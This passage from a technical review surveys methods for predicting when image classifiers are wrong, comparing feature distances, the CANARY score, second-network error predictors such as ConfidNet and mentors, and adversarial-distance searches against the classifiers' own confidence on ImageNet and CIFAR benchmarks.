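"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" reports that the Trust Score picked out errors better than the classifiers' own confidence on five small benchmark data sets. But this advantage shrank as a network trained for longer on a small set of digits and became more accurate. On larger image collections, the Trust Score gave little or no improvement, and the paper calls the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

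### How well distances predict errors

Shin and Kim tested these scores on failure labels, using five ImageNet classifiers and images that differ from the training data but still belong to known classes. Each classifier faced 77 test sets. Of these, 75 come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The average AUROC on three of the networks was:

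| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

None of the distances beats MSP, and the Trust Score, the only one that uses the predicted label, comes closest.

The Mahalanobis score of 0.42 on ViT-B/16 is worse than guessing, meaning that wrong predictions tended to lie closer to a class mean than right ones. This is odd because Müller and Hein found the distance very good at detecting new classes on a network with the same augreg training and the same accuracy (84.5%). The difference between the two tasks may explain part of this. But Shin and Kim report 0.80 for the same distance on the same network when they test it on ObjectNet, another collection of real photographs of familiar objects.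 They don't explain the gap, so the 0.42 is better evidence that the distance is erratic than that it is consistently smaller for wrong predictions.

Distances also predict errors less well than output probabilities do on ordinary test images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one CIFAR-10 classifier, which misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images, and measured each image's distance to the centre of its predicted class. Misclassified images were farther away on average (0.71 against 0.56), but distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) likewise found, across several kinds of network and four data sets, that simple scores based on the output probabilities generally work best for detecting misclassifications.

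The way training arranges the features may be part of the reason. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) shows that, with long enough training, the features of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the network increasingly behaves as if it picks the class with the nearest mean. For such a network, knowing which mean is nearest, and by how much, adds little to the logits. This would also explain why the Trust Score's advantage faded as Jiang and colleagues' network improved.

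In Gogulapati's experiment, adding the distance to MSP and entropy made error detection worse, although a score weaker than MSP could still help when combined with it if it catches different errors. A logistic regression on MSP and entropy had an AUROC of 0.924, and adding the distance lowered this to 0.881. Among the 5,000 predictions that each score ranked as most reliable, 8 were wrong for entropy alone and 34 were wrong for the three-way combination.

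The rank correlation between the distance and MSP was only about 0.39, so the distance did not merely duplicate MSP. Gogulapati suggests that the part that differs from MSP may be mostly noise for predicting errors. The method of combining the signals may also be at fault. Most confidences lie close together just below 1, where tiny differences still help rank the predictions, and a noisy distance of ordinary size can scramble that ranking. Gogulapati did not test either explanation, and the result comes from a single training run with a deliberately simple distance.

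### CANARY

Shin and Kim looked for the part of the features that still helps once MSP is known. They called the resulting method CANARY.

They begin with a geometric argument for why an image's features should contain information that MSP misses. MSP reduces all of those features to a single number. On a hillside, one direction leads straight up, and a small step at right angles to it barely changes your altitude. Similarly, at any given image, MSP changes fastest in one direction of the 768-dimensional feature space, and small steps in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave MSP almost unchanged. Two images can therefore have noticeably different features and almost the same confidence.

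The argument holds only locally, because the steepest direction differs from image to image. It also applies to any single-number score, including CANARY's own. So it shows only that features can vary without changing MSP. Shin and Kim use experiments to find out which of those variations are related to errors.

The main experiment compared many versions of a feature distance, first alone and then combined with MSP. Alone, the distance to the predicted class's training images beat the distance to all training images by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. When each was combined with MSP, the advantage fell to about 0.2 points. How well an image fits its predicted class is very useful information, but MSP already provides most of it. Shin and Kim call this overlap conditional redundancy. They conclude that the useful information MSP lacks is whether an image looks typical of its class in the directions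 that don't separate the classes.

CANARY first applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the features of the training images that the network classified correctly. This finds the directions in which the features vary most, and CANARY removes the top 512, on the reasoning that these contain the differences between classes:

r = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of those features, the columns of V are the 512 directions, and r is the residual, the part of the features left over. On ViT-B/16 the residual has 256 dimensions.

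CANARY then measures the distance d from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the residuals of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Shin and Kim chose this distance over a Gaussian model because the distribution of residuals differs between networks. In ViT-B/16 the residuals are close to Gaussian, and fitting a separate Gaussian to each class works as well as using the distance alone (AUROC 0.748 against 0.747). In ConvNeXt-B extreme values are much more common, and the separate Gaussians do worse (0.746 against 0.771).

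A distance and a probability are on different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles. The residual score s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images whose distance is greater than d. If 1% of them lie farther out, s_r is 0.01. The MSP score s_m is a similar percentile, and it is low when confidence is low. Percentiles also spread out the confidences crowded just below 1, which should reduce the scrambling that Gogulapati suspects.

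The final score is a weighted sum of logarithms:

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Shin and Kim choose the weight w separately for each network to maximize AUROC on ordinary validation images, so they need no shifted images. On the five main networks, w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so MSP always gets most of the weight. If an image has middling confidence (s_m = 0.5) and a very unusual residual (s_r = 0.01), its combined score, after undoing the logarithm, is 0.5^0.95 × 0.01^0.05 = 0.41 when w is 0.95, only a little below the 0.5 from MSP alone. When w is 0.70, the combined score falls to 0.15.

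The stored residuals for ImageNet take up about 0.6 gigabytes with ViT-B/16, and scoring one image takes about 50 millionths of a second on a desktop graphics card.

The projection matters less than the reasoning behind it suggests. On Swin-B, another transformer, the combined AUROC changed by less than 0.001 whether Shin and Kim removed 512 directions or none. Their explanation is that information repeating MSP does no harm after the combination, so removing it beforehand makes little difference. That is plausible, but it means the projection's main practical benefit is having fewer numbers to store.

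Restricting the neighbours to the predicted class matters more under shift than the 0.2 points suggest. On ImageNet-A, the restricted distance improved on MSP for every network, while a distance to all training images helped less and gave worse results than MSP for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim also found that classes with widely scattered residuals have higher error rates, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64. CANARY doesn't adjust its distances for each class's scatter, so part of its signal may only reflect that some classes are harder than others.

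### What CANARY gains

With five networks and 77 test sets each, there were 385 conditions. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores, MSP among them. On excess AURC, CANARY was at least as good as MSP in 382 conditions and the best of all 20 scores in 308. On AUROC it was at least as good as MSP in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The average gains were much less striking:

| Network | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | AUROC of MSP, shifted images | AUROC of CANARY, shifted images | Weight on MSP |
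|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

Out of every 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, CANARY puts only 8 more in the right order on ViT-B/16 and 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. The count of 382 therefore shows that the gain is consistent, not that it is large. The conditions also aren't independent, since 75 of each network's 77 test sets are damaged copies of the same validation photographs.

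Consistency has practical value because most of the alternatives sometimes make error prediction much worse. The closest rival is SIRC, from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022). Like CANARY, it adds information from the features to a softmax score, but that information doesn't depend on the predicted class. The stronger of its two versions roughly tied with CANARY on ResNet-50. Over all five networks, it matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 289 of the 385 conditions, and it lost at most 0.039 of AUROC. The Trust Score lost up to 0.133. CANARY's way of combining scores doesn't by itself prevent such losses. When Shin and Kim used it to combine MSP with two versions of a different feature score on four networks, the result was worse than MSP in six of the eight cases.

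The gains were largest on natural images. On ImageNet-R, CANARY raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-B4 from 0.813 to 0.841. But fDBD, a score based on an image's distance from the decision boundary, did better than CANARY on ImageNet-R with all five networks, reaching 0.851 with EfficientNet-B4. Still, fDBD would be a risky replacement, since it matched MSP's excess AURC in only 53 of the 385 conditions. Every score did poorly on ImageNet-A. With ResNet-50, MSP had an AUROC of 0.554 and CANARY 0.556, both barely better than guessing.

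The table shows that CANARY gains more where MSP ranks ordinary images less well. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, though they note that they observed it in their data and have not derived it. If MSP already puts most errors at the bottom, a second signal has few left to move. The residual adds more new information when MSP ranks badly, and the tuning gives it more weight. A user can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate the benefit before meeting any shifted ones.

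To check that the pattern doesn't just reflect differences between kinds of network, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same design and early training but different fine-tuning. On the first, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 and CANARY's gain under shift was 0.0008. On the second, MSP had an AUROC of 0.865 and the gain was 0.0042. The second version was slightly more accurate, so a more accurate network doesn't necessarily have less to gain. The comparison is suggestive, but fine-tuning also changes the features, so the quality of MSP may not be the only difference that matters.

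Cattelan and Silva's tuned adjustment of the logits, which greatly improved the ranking on another EfficientNet, may also provide some of the same benefit with less computation. None of the 19 scores in Shin and Kim's comparison uses it. Where CANARY helps most, it is compared with a version of MSP that may be easy to repair, and these results don't show how much of the gain would remain after the repair.

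Results were similar outside the five main networks. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 136 of 150 conditions. Its average gains over MSP were 0.0044 and 0.0011, but fDBD had a higher average than CANARY on both classifiers. On DINOv2, which learns its features without labels, CANARY beat MSP in all 77 conditions, by an average of 0.0019.

### Errors that look typical

CANARY can't detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. If the features of a photo of a frog lie among those of ordinary ships in every direction, the network will be confident, the residual will be typical of a ship, and both parts of the score will be high. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding other signals, such as the distance to the decision boundary or a check on the raw image. They believe that only some hard natural images are like this,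 since CANARY still improves on MSP on ImageNet-A. However, many errors there still rank above correct answers, as the AUROCs are only between 0.56 and 0.71.

The other distances have the same weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which images of a class absent from the training data overlapped with a known class in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance. A network learns features that separate its training classes, and it may never learn the features that would distinguish a new class.

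Still, a distance can miss a sign of error that the features contain. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Its failure rate falls from 64% in the least confident quarter of image pairs to 6% in the most confident. Within each quarter, the network's confidence ranks failures little better than chance, which is partly to be expected because the pairs have similar confidence. But a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's features to predict its failures, still separates failures from successes within each quarter. Unlike a distance, a probe learns which directions in the feature space matter from examples of the network's mistakes.

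## Training a second network to predict the first one's errors

A probe learns from examples of a network's mistakes, and an accurate network makes few. Szegedy and colleagues' small digit classifier made no mistakes on its training images and only 164 on its test images.

The shortage also distorts training. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this prediction right?", the usual loss is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true answer. Suppose 1% of a classifier's predictions are wrong. A second network that gives every prediction a 99% chance of being right can't distinguish the wrong predictions from the right ones, yet its average loss is only 0.056, compared with 0.693 for one that always outputs 50%.

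In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained large networks to predict whether a classifier's outputs on ImageNet were correct, using binary cross-entropy and two other established losses. The networks accepted almost all the correct predictions but also almost all the wrong ones. The paper proposes a loss with separately adjustable penalties, so that accepting a wrong prediction can be penalized more heavily than rejecting a correct one.

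These results depend on a fixed cut-off, usually 0.5. A second network that scored every correct prediction 0.9 and every wrong one 0.6 would accept them all at that cut-off, even though it ranked them perfectly. Luo and colleagues' finding therefore shows that a shortage of errors raises the scores, but not how much it harms the ranking.

### ConfidNet's graded target

Another remedy is to learn more from each example. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) replace the right-or-wrong target with a graded one, the probability that the classifier gave to the true class (true class probability, or TCP). Their second network, ConfidNet, learns to estimate TCP. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a frog probabilities of 0.70 for ship, 0.25 for frog and 0.05 for everything else. MSP is 0.70, but TCP is 0.25. TCP equals MSP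 whenever the classifier is right, and is lower whenever it is wrong.

Some values of TCP determine whether the prediction is right. If TCP is above 1/2, the other classes' probabilities add up to less than 1/2, so the true class has the highest probability and the prediction must be right. If TCP is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be above 1/K because the probabilities sum to 1, so the prediction must be wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With ten classes, for example, a prediction that gives the true class 0.4 is right if the next highest probability is 0.3, but wrong if another class has 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the TCPs of right and wrong predictions, possibly because modern networks tend to give extreme probabilities.

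These guarantees don't apply to ConfidNet's output, which is only an estimate of TCP. The estimate can be above 1/2 even when the prediction is wrong. Computing TCP itself requires the true label, and anyone who has the label can check the prediction directly.

ConfidNet takes the classifier's penultimate features and passes them through five fully connected layers to produce a number c between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared error over N images:

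L = (1/N) Σₙ (c(xₙ) − TCP(xₙ))²

Corbière and colleagues first train only ConfidNet's own layers. They then copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy together with ConfidNet. The original classifier stays the same throughout, so its predictions don't change.

To see whether the graded target helps, they also trained ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels with binary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the graded target raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 48% to 50%. They attribute the gain to TCP's distinction between near misses and badly wrong predictions, which right-or-wrong labels lack, and say this extra detail matters most when there are few errors.

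The graded target also has a drawback. A network that minimises squared error learns the average target for inputs it cannot tell apart. Suppose the classifier's probabilities were exactly true. An image would then belong to class i with probability pᵢ, and in that case its TCP would be pᵢ, so the average is Σ pᵢ². Compare two images in a ten-class problem:

| Image | Probabilities | MSP | Σ pᵢ² |
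|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65, with the other nine classes sharing 0.35 equally | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.60 and 0.40, with the rest at zero | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The prediction for image A is more likely to be right, but a perfectly trained ConfidNet would rank B higher. If the classifier's probabilities were true, ConfidNet could at best match MSP and would sometimes do worse. ConfidNet can beat MSP only where those probabilities are wrong and the error can be detected from the classifier's features.

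Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the same images as the classifier, although a classifier makes mistakes on a smaller share of the images it was trained on. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy was 96% on the training images and 66% on held-out ones. But the training set was much larger, so with a tenth of the images held out, each set contained about 2,000 mistakes, and ConfidNet did about equally well when trained on either. On the digits, where the classifier was over 97% accurate on both sets, the held-out set contained far fewer mistakes than the training set. Training ConfidNet on the held-out set cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 57% to 33% for the simplest network. A larger held-out set would contain more mistakes, but it would leave fewer images for training the classifier.

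Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, report averages over five runs:

| Data set | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simplest network | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| House numbers | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.872 |

The gains are small but mostly larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.003 or less. Jaeger and colleagues later found a similar gain on CIFAR-10 with a different network, though ConfidNet did much worse than MSP on some other data.

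### Manufacturing errors

Corbière and colleagues (2019) suggest creating errors artificially, and Aigrain and Detyniecki did this the same year for Introspection-Net. Their digit classifier was 99.65% accurate, so it made only 35 mistakes on 10,000 test images. To get more, they covered a sixteenth of each test image with a black square of 7 by 7 pixels and kept the images that the classifier then got wrong. They also made adversarial examples by three methods and added images from other sources, such as random noise and pictures of clothing.

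Introspection-Net takes the classifier's logits as input. It has three fully connected layers and learns to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one by minimising squared error. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, differed between correctly classified digits and adversarial examples. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, but between 3.4 and 10.8 for the three sets of adversarial examples.

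They repeated the experiment with a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Each row below shows how well three scores separated correct predictions from one kind of misclassified image, measured by AUROC:

| Misclassified images | MSP | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a black square | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.698 |
| Adversarial, one step (FGSM) | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.944 |
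| Adversarial, many small steps (BIM) | 0.144 | 0.561 | 0.979 |
| Adversarial, smallest change (DeepFool) | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.997 |
| Uniform random noise | 0.856 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

The largest gain is on BIM, where MSP is far worse than guessing. The classifier usually had higher confidence on these images than on the ones it got right, so reversing MSP would have given an AUROC of 0.856. But reversing it would fail on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label and so leaves the classifier with an average confidence of only 54%. MSP detects those images better than Introspection-Net does. But Introspection-Net performs well on both attacks, so its user doesn't need to know which one to expect.

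On the photographs with black squares, Introspection-Net gains only 0.022 over MSP, and its precision-recall area for correct predictions is slightly lower (65.8% against 67.7%). Aigrain and Detyniecki call these images "errors" and use them in place of ordinary mistakes, but the images may be a poor substitute. MSP usually has an AUROC above 0.9 for a CIFAR-10 classifier's natural mistakes but only 0.676 on these images, so the black squares seem to cause mistakes that are unusually hard to detect from confidence.

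Introspection-Net trained on 700 examples of each kind of misclassified image in the test. Its near-perfect scores on noise and digits therefore show that it can recognise more images of a kind it has already seen, but not that it would recognise a new attack or source of images. Aigrain and Detyniecki acknowledge that needing such examples is one of the method's main drawbacks.

Aigrain and Detyniecki kept only altered images that the classifier got wrong and paired them with unaltered ones, so no altered image in the training data has a correct prediction. Introspection-Net could therefore do well on this data by learning to recognise altered images, and it would then reject the many altered images that a classifier still gets right.

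Han and Zhang avoid this by keeping both kinds, including images on which an attack failed. Their error predictor, which they call a mentor, also differs in that it processes the image itself through its own pretrained layers, so it doesn't use introspection. During training, one part of the mentor learns to imitate the classifier's probabilities, and another learns to predict whether the classifier is right, using a binary cross-entropy loss. Training gradually shifts emphasis from imitation to error prediction. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which keeps the mentor from predicting "right" every time.

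Han and Zhang trained separate mentors on ordinary images, mildly corrupted images and adversarial images, then tested each one on all three. They kept every altered copy of an image in the same split, training or test, as its original. They scored each mentor by averaging its accuracy on the first network's right predictions and its accuracy on the wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. The mentors trained on adversarial images had the highest average on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their lead may be partly due to the test, since four of its nine image sets were adversarial.

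Mentors predicted errors best when they were trained on slightly changed images. For one attack on CIFAR-10, a mentor scored 74.3% after training on images whose pixels had changed by at most one of 255 brightness steps, but 49.7%, no better than guessing, when the limit was eight steps. Han and Zhang's explanation is that slightly changed images stay close to the classifier's decision boundary and so reveal where it lies. Another possible reason is that stronger attacks fail less often, which leaves fewer altered images with correct predictions and gives the training data the same weakness as Introspection-Net's.

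Han and Zhang combined the best choices into one mentor and compared it with other error predictors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It scored 70.4%, against 66.7% for Luo and colleagues' loss, 65.1% for MSP and 59.3% for ConfidNet. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because ConfidNet and Luo and colleagues' method had trained only on errors from unaltered images. It also uses fixed cut-offs, so a predictor that ranks well could still score badly.

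A mentor trained on one classifier's errors predicted another classifier's errors nearly as well, even when one was a convolutional network and the other a transformer. This makes mentors easier to reuse, but it also suggests that they mostly learn which images are hard for classifiers in general, rather than the weaknesses specific to the network they are judging.

### Asking why the answer is not another class

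A second network can also learn without any examples of errors. In *Introspective Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) train the second network to name the object again, so every labelled image is useful whether or not the classifier got it right. This network's input comes from questions of the form "why class P, rather than class Q?" If the classifier labels a bird a spoonbill, one question is "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?"

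The method turns this question into numbers by pretending that the right label is flamingo. It then computes how training would change the classifier's last layer to make it give that answer. These proposed changes are gradients, and the method only records them, leaving the classifier as it was. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weights of class j is:

gⱼ = (pⱼ − tⱼ) h

Here h is the list of penultimate features, pⱼ is the probability of class j, and tⱼ is 1 for class Q and 0 for every other class. Prabhushankar and AlRegib give the example of a handwritten 5 with the digit 0 as the alternative class Q. The classifier gives the 5 a probability close to 1 and every other digit a probability close to 0. The gradient is then about h for the 5's weights, −h for the 0's weights and nearly zero for the rest. Their picture of the gradients shows this pattern.

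A classifier with K classes has K such questions, one for each choice of Q, but a single backward pass is enough for all of them. Adding the gradients for all K choices gives (K pⱼ − 1) h for class j. A three-layer network takes these sums as input and predicts the class.

The formula also shows that the gradients contain no information beyond h and the probabilities, which the classifier has already computed. Any benefit must come from how the gradients arrange that information. They have one number for each pair of a feature and a class. For a network with 768 features and 1,000 classes, that is 768,000 numbers per image, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib call the method prohibitive when there are many classes.

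On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the second network changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points with all four classifiers, and the smallest went from 91.02% to 90.93%. On corrupted versions of the test images, it raised the smallest classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 71.4%. It helped most with blurring and least with changes in brightness or contrast. When the classifier had already been trained with AugMix, a method that makes networks more robust to corruption, accuracy stayed at about 89.9% but the calibration error fell by 43%.

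None of these figures measures how well the second network predicts the classifier's errors. Its confidence could serve as the score, or a prediction could be distrusted when the two networks disagree. The better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking of predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The second network also depends entirely on the classifier's features. Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn that it will strengthen any bias in the classifier, and they suggest having a person check between the two stages in sensitive uses.

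### Following activations through the layers

ConfidNet, Introspection-Net and introspective learning all take their input from near the end of the classifier, but a mistake might leave clearer signs in earlier layers. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) join the activations of a digit classifier's 12 hidden layers into one list of 2,400 numbers. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduces the list to a few numbers. A small network then uses these to estimate the logarithm of the classifier's error. In the resulting map, images of the same class form clusters, and the mistakes lie around the edges. Pardo and colleagues present this as an illustration. The autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the activations, which may not be what reveals a mistake.

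A more elaborate monitor treats the activations as a signal that changes from layer to layer. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, records them at five depths of a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At each depth, the monitor reduces the activations to 112 numbers:

- 64 describe how strongly different frequencies appear in short stretches of the signal.
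- 32 describe patterns at several scales, using a related technique called wavelets.
- 16 are statistics such as the mean and variance.

A small recurrent network processes the five sets of numbers one at a time, in both directions. The monitor outputs the probability that the classifier is wrong and is trained with binary cross-entropy.

The second network trains in stages. It starts with unaltered images that the classifier gets right or wrong, then adds rotated, shifted and noisy images, and then adversarial ones. In the last stage, half the examples are unaltered, 30% are adversarial and 20% are rotated, shifted or noisy. Arunan J introduced these stages because training directly on adversarial examples was unstable.

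The monitor is based on the idea that a mistake disturbs the smooth change in frequencies from one layer to the next. Arunan J calls the size of this change spectral drift. Drift averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones. With 10,000 images, a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation between images. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, drift alone would have an AUROC of about 0.55.

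The full monitor did much better in some runs. Its AUROC on natural mistakes was 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Two runs apparently succeeded and one learned nothing useful, so the average of 0.790 is not close to any run's result. The frequency analysis may not be responsible for the successes. Removing it raised the first seed's result from 0.909 to 0.958, although Arunan J cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. On a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, the monitor reached only 0.519.

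The paper reports a surprisingly low AUROC of 0.505 for MSP, which would mean the classifier's confidence is almost useless for finding its mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues measured 0.937 for MSP, averaged over five runs, on another CIFAR-10 network with nearly the same accuracy (94.3%). The networks have different designs, but other CIFAR-10 classifiers have also given values around 0.91 to 0.95. Arunan J attributes the low baselines to the difficulty of detecting natural mistakes, which come from the same data as the correct predictions, but Jaeger and colleagues got their higher value on that same task.

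Before comparing the monitor with MSP, a reader should therefore check the test program for two possible faults. A difference in how it prepares the images may have lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94%, or it may have matched scores with the wrong images, which would bring the result for every score based on the output down to about 0.5. Five of the seven baselines, including an ensemble, lie between 0.502 and 0.529, which fits the second fault but doesn't prove it. The simplest check is to run the same program on a public classifier whose MSP result is already known.

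The monitor may also have been tested on images it saw during training. Arunan J takes natural mistakes from the validation set for both training and testing, and doesn't describe a split between them. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 600 mistakes in 10,000 images, and the monitor has 1.3 million parameters, enough to memorise them. MSP isn't trained on these mistakes, so an overlap would raise the monitor's score but not MSP's. Testing the monitor on images kept out of every stage of training would show whether it had learned to recognise mistakes or only memorised them.

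## Using adversarial perturbations to find confident errors

A network trained to predict mistakes needs labelled mistakes to learn from. Another approach scores each prediction without labels, by attacking the input and measuring how large a change flips the prediction. Two predictions can have the same confidence even though a tiny change to the pixels flips one and the other needs a much larger change. If wrong predictions are easier to flip than right ones with the same confidence, the size of the change will help find errors that confidence misses.

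### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's two highest class scores are equal. An input's distance to this boundary is the size of the smallest change that flips its prediction. Computing this distance exactly is intractable for modern networks, but there is a simple linear estimate.

Let a be the predicted class, b another class, and g(x) = z_a(x) − z_b(x) the gap between their logits. Let w = ∇z_a − ∇z_b be the gradient of that gap, which has one number per pixel for how fast the gap grows as the pixel brightens. For a small change r:

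g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + w · r

The prediction flips when the gap reaches zero. The shortest change that achieves this points straight against w, because sideways movement adds length without reducing the gap. Its length is:

distance ≈ g(x) / ‖w‖

Suppose an image has only two pixels and logits of 6 for cat and 2 for dog, a gap of 4. If w = (3, 4), its length is 5 and the distance to the boundary is 4/5 = 0.8. The change that reaches the boundary is (−0.48, −0.64), which lowers the gap by 3 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.64 = 4. A second image with the same logits, and therefore the same 98% confidence, but with w = (6, 8) is only 0.4 from the boundary.

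With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest over all the alternatives, and the class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. A class that scores 6 points lower than the predicted class, with a gradient difference of length 20, is only 0.3 away.

The gap can be computed from the logits alone, so any new information about errors must come from the gradients. The estimate assumes that the scores change linearly, which holds only near the image. DeepFool, one of the attacks used against Introspection-Net, therefore repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes.

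### Why errors might lie near the boundary

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested where a network makes errors on an artificial task, which was to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A formula generates each drawing, so the researchers could change the curve, recompute the right answer and estimate the distance to the true boundary, where the right answer changes. Their network trained on 66 million drawings and reached 98.75% accuracy. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on borderline cases, with 53% of the misclassified drawings lying within the smallest distance measured from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings.

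An attack measures how far an image is from the network's own decision boundary. Pixel changes that were hard to see cut accuracy to 12.9%, and they worked on both easy and difficult drawings. The network's boundary therefore passes close to almost every image, so a small distance is only weak evidence that the drawing itself is borderline.

On photographs, the size of the change needed to flip a prediction shows where confidence is too high. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, sorted the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet into ten equal groups by this size. Accuracy was higher in the groups that needed larger changes. Confidence generally exceeded accuracy by the most in the groups that were easiest to flip, and was close to accuracy in the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, since its easiest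 group was fairly well calibrated.

Confidence also rose from group to group, so this result doesn't show whether distance helps predict errors once the confidence is known. Testing that requires comparing images with the same confidence.

### Adversarial Distance

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) bases a search for confident errors on that comparison. The paper describes a physician who wants to check a diagnostic program before relying on it. The physician has many unlabelled images, time to label a few, and no access to the program's internals. Checking the least confident predictions would reveal errors, but not confident ones.

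For each image x with confidence p, they compute:

Adversarial Distance = (perturbation needed to flip x) − (perturbation expected at confidence p)

The perturbation is the average absolute change per pixel. The Boundary Attack finds it using only the network's predicted labels. The attack starts from an image that the network already labels differently from the original, such as one covered in noise, and moves in random steps along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping the different label. The expected perturbation comes from a smooth curve fitted to the perturbations and confidences of all the images. None of these steps requires the true labels.

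Suppose it typically takes a perturbation of 0.020 to flip the prediction for an image with 95% confidence, but for one such image it takes only 0.008. That image's Adversarial Distance is −0.012. For another image, with 70% confidence, it takes 0.007, and 0.006 is typical, so its Adversarial Distance is +0.001. The search sends the first image to the physician before the second because its perturbation is unusually small for its confidence, even though it is larger than the second image's.

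To judge a search, Bennette and colleagues use the Standardized Discovery Ratio (SDR), which Maurer and Bennette had introduced in 2019:

SDR = (errors found) / Σ(1 − confidence)

The sum is over the images that the person checked. For 50 images with a mean confidence of 0.9, the sum is 50 × 0.1 = 5 expected errors. If 12 of the predictions are wrong, the SDR is 12/5 = 2.4. The other 38 are correct, so even a good search raises many false alarms.

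An SDR above 1 can arise in two ways. The classifier may be overconfident in general, in which case checking images at random would also give a high ratio. Or the search may pick out the wrong predictions among those with the same confidence, which is possible even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Bennette and colleagues reduced the first effect by temperature scaling each classifier on validation images, and included a random search for comparison.

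They trained one convolutional network on each of three data sets, creating a different weakness each time:

| Data set | Task | Planted weakness | Predictions searched | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle13, 25,000 pets | cat or dog | no black cats in training | "cat" | 81% |
| CelebA, 202,599 faces | male or female | trained in colour, tested in greyscale | "male" | 81% |
| UT-Zap50K, 50,025 items of footwear | shoe or not | three times as much training as needed | "not shoe" | 94% |

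Each search chose 50 images from a random set of 2,000 that the network had assigned to the searched class with more than 65% confidence. Bennette and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per data set and averaged the results. The repetitions used the same network and drew from the same pool of test images, so they show that the result doesn't depend on which 2,000 images were drawn, but not that it would hold for another network.

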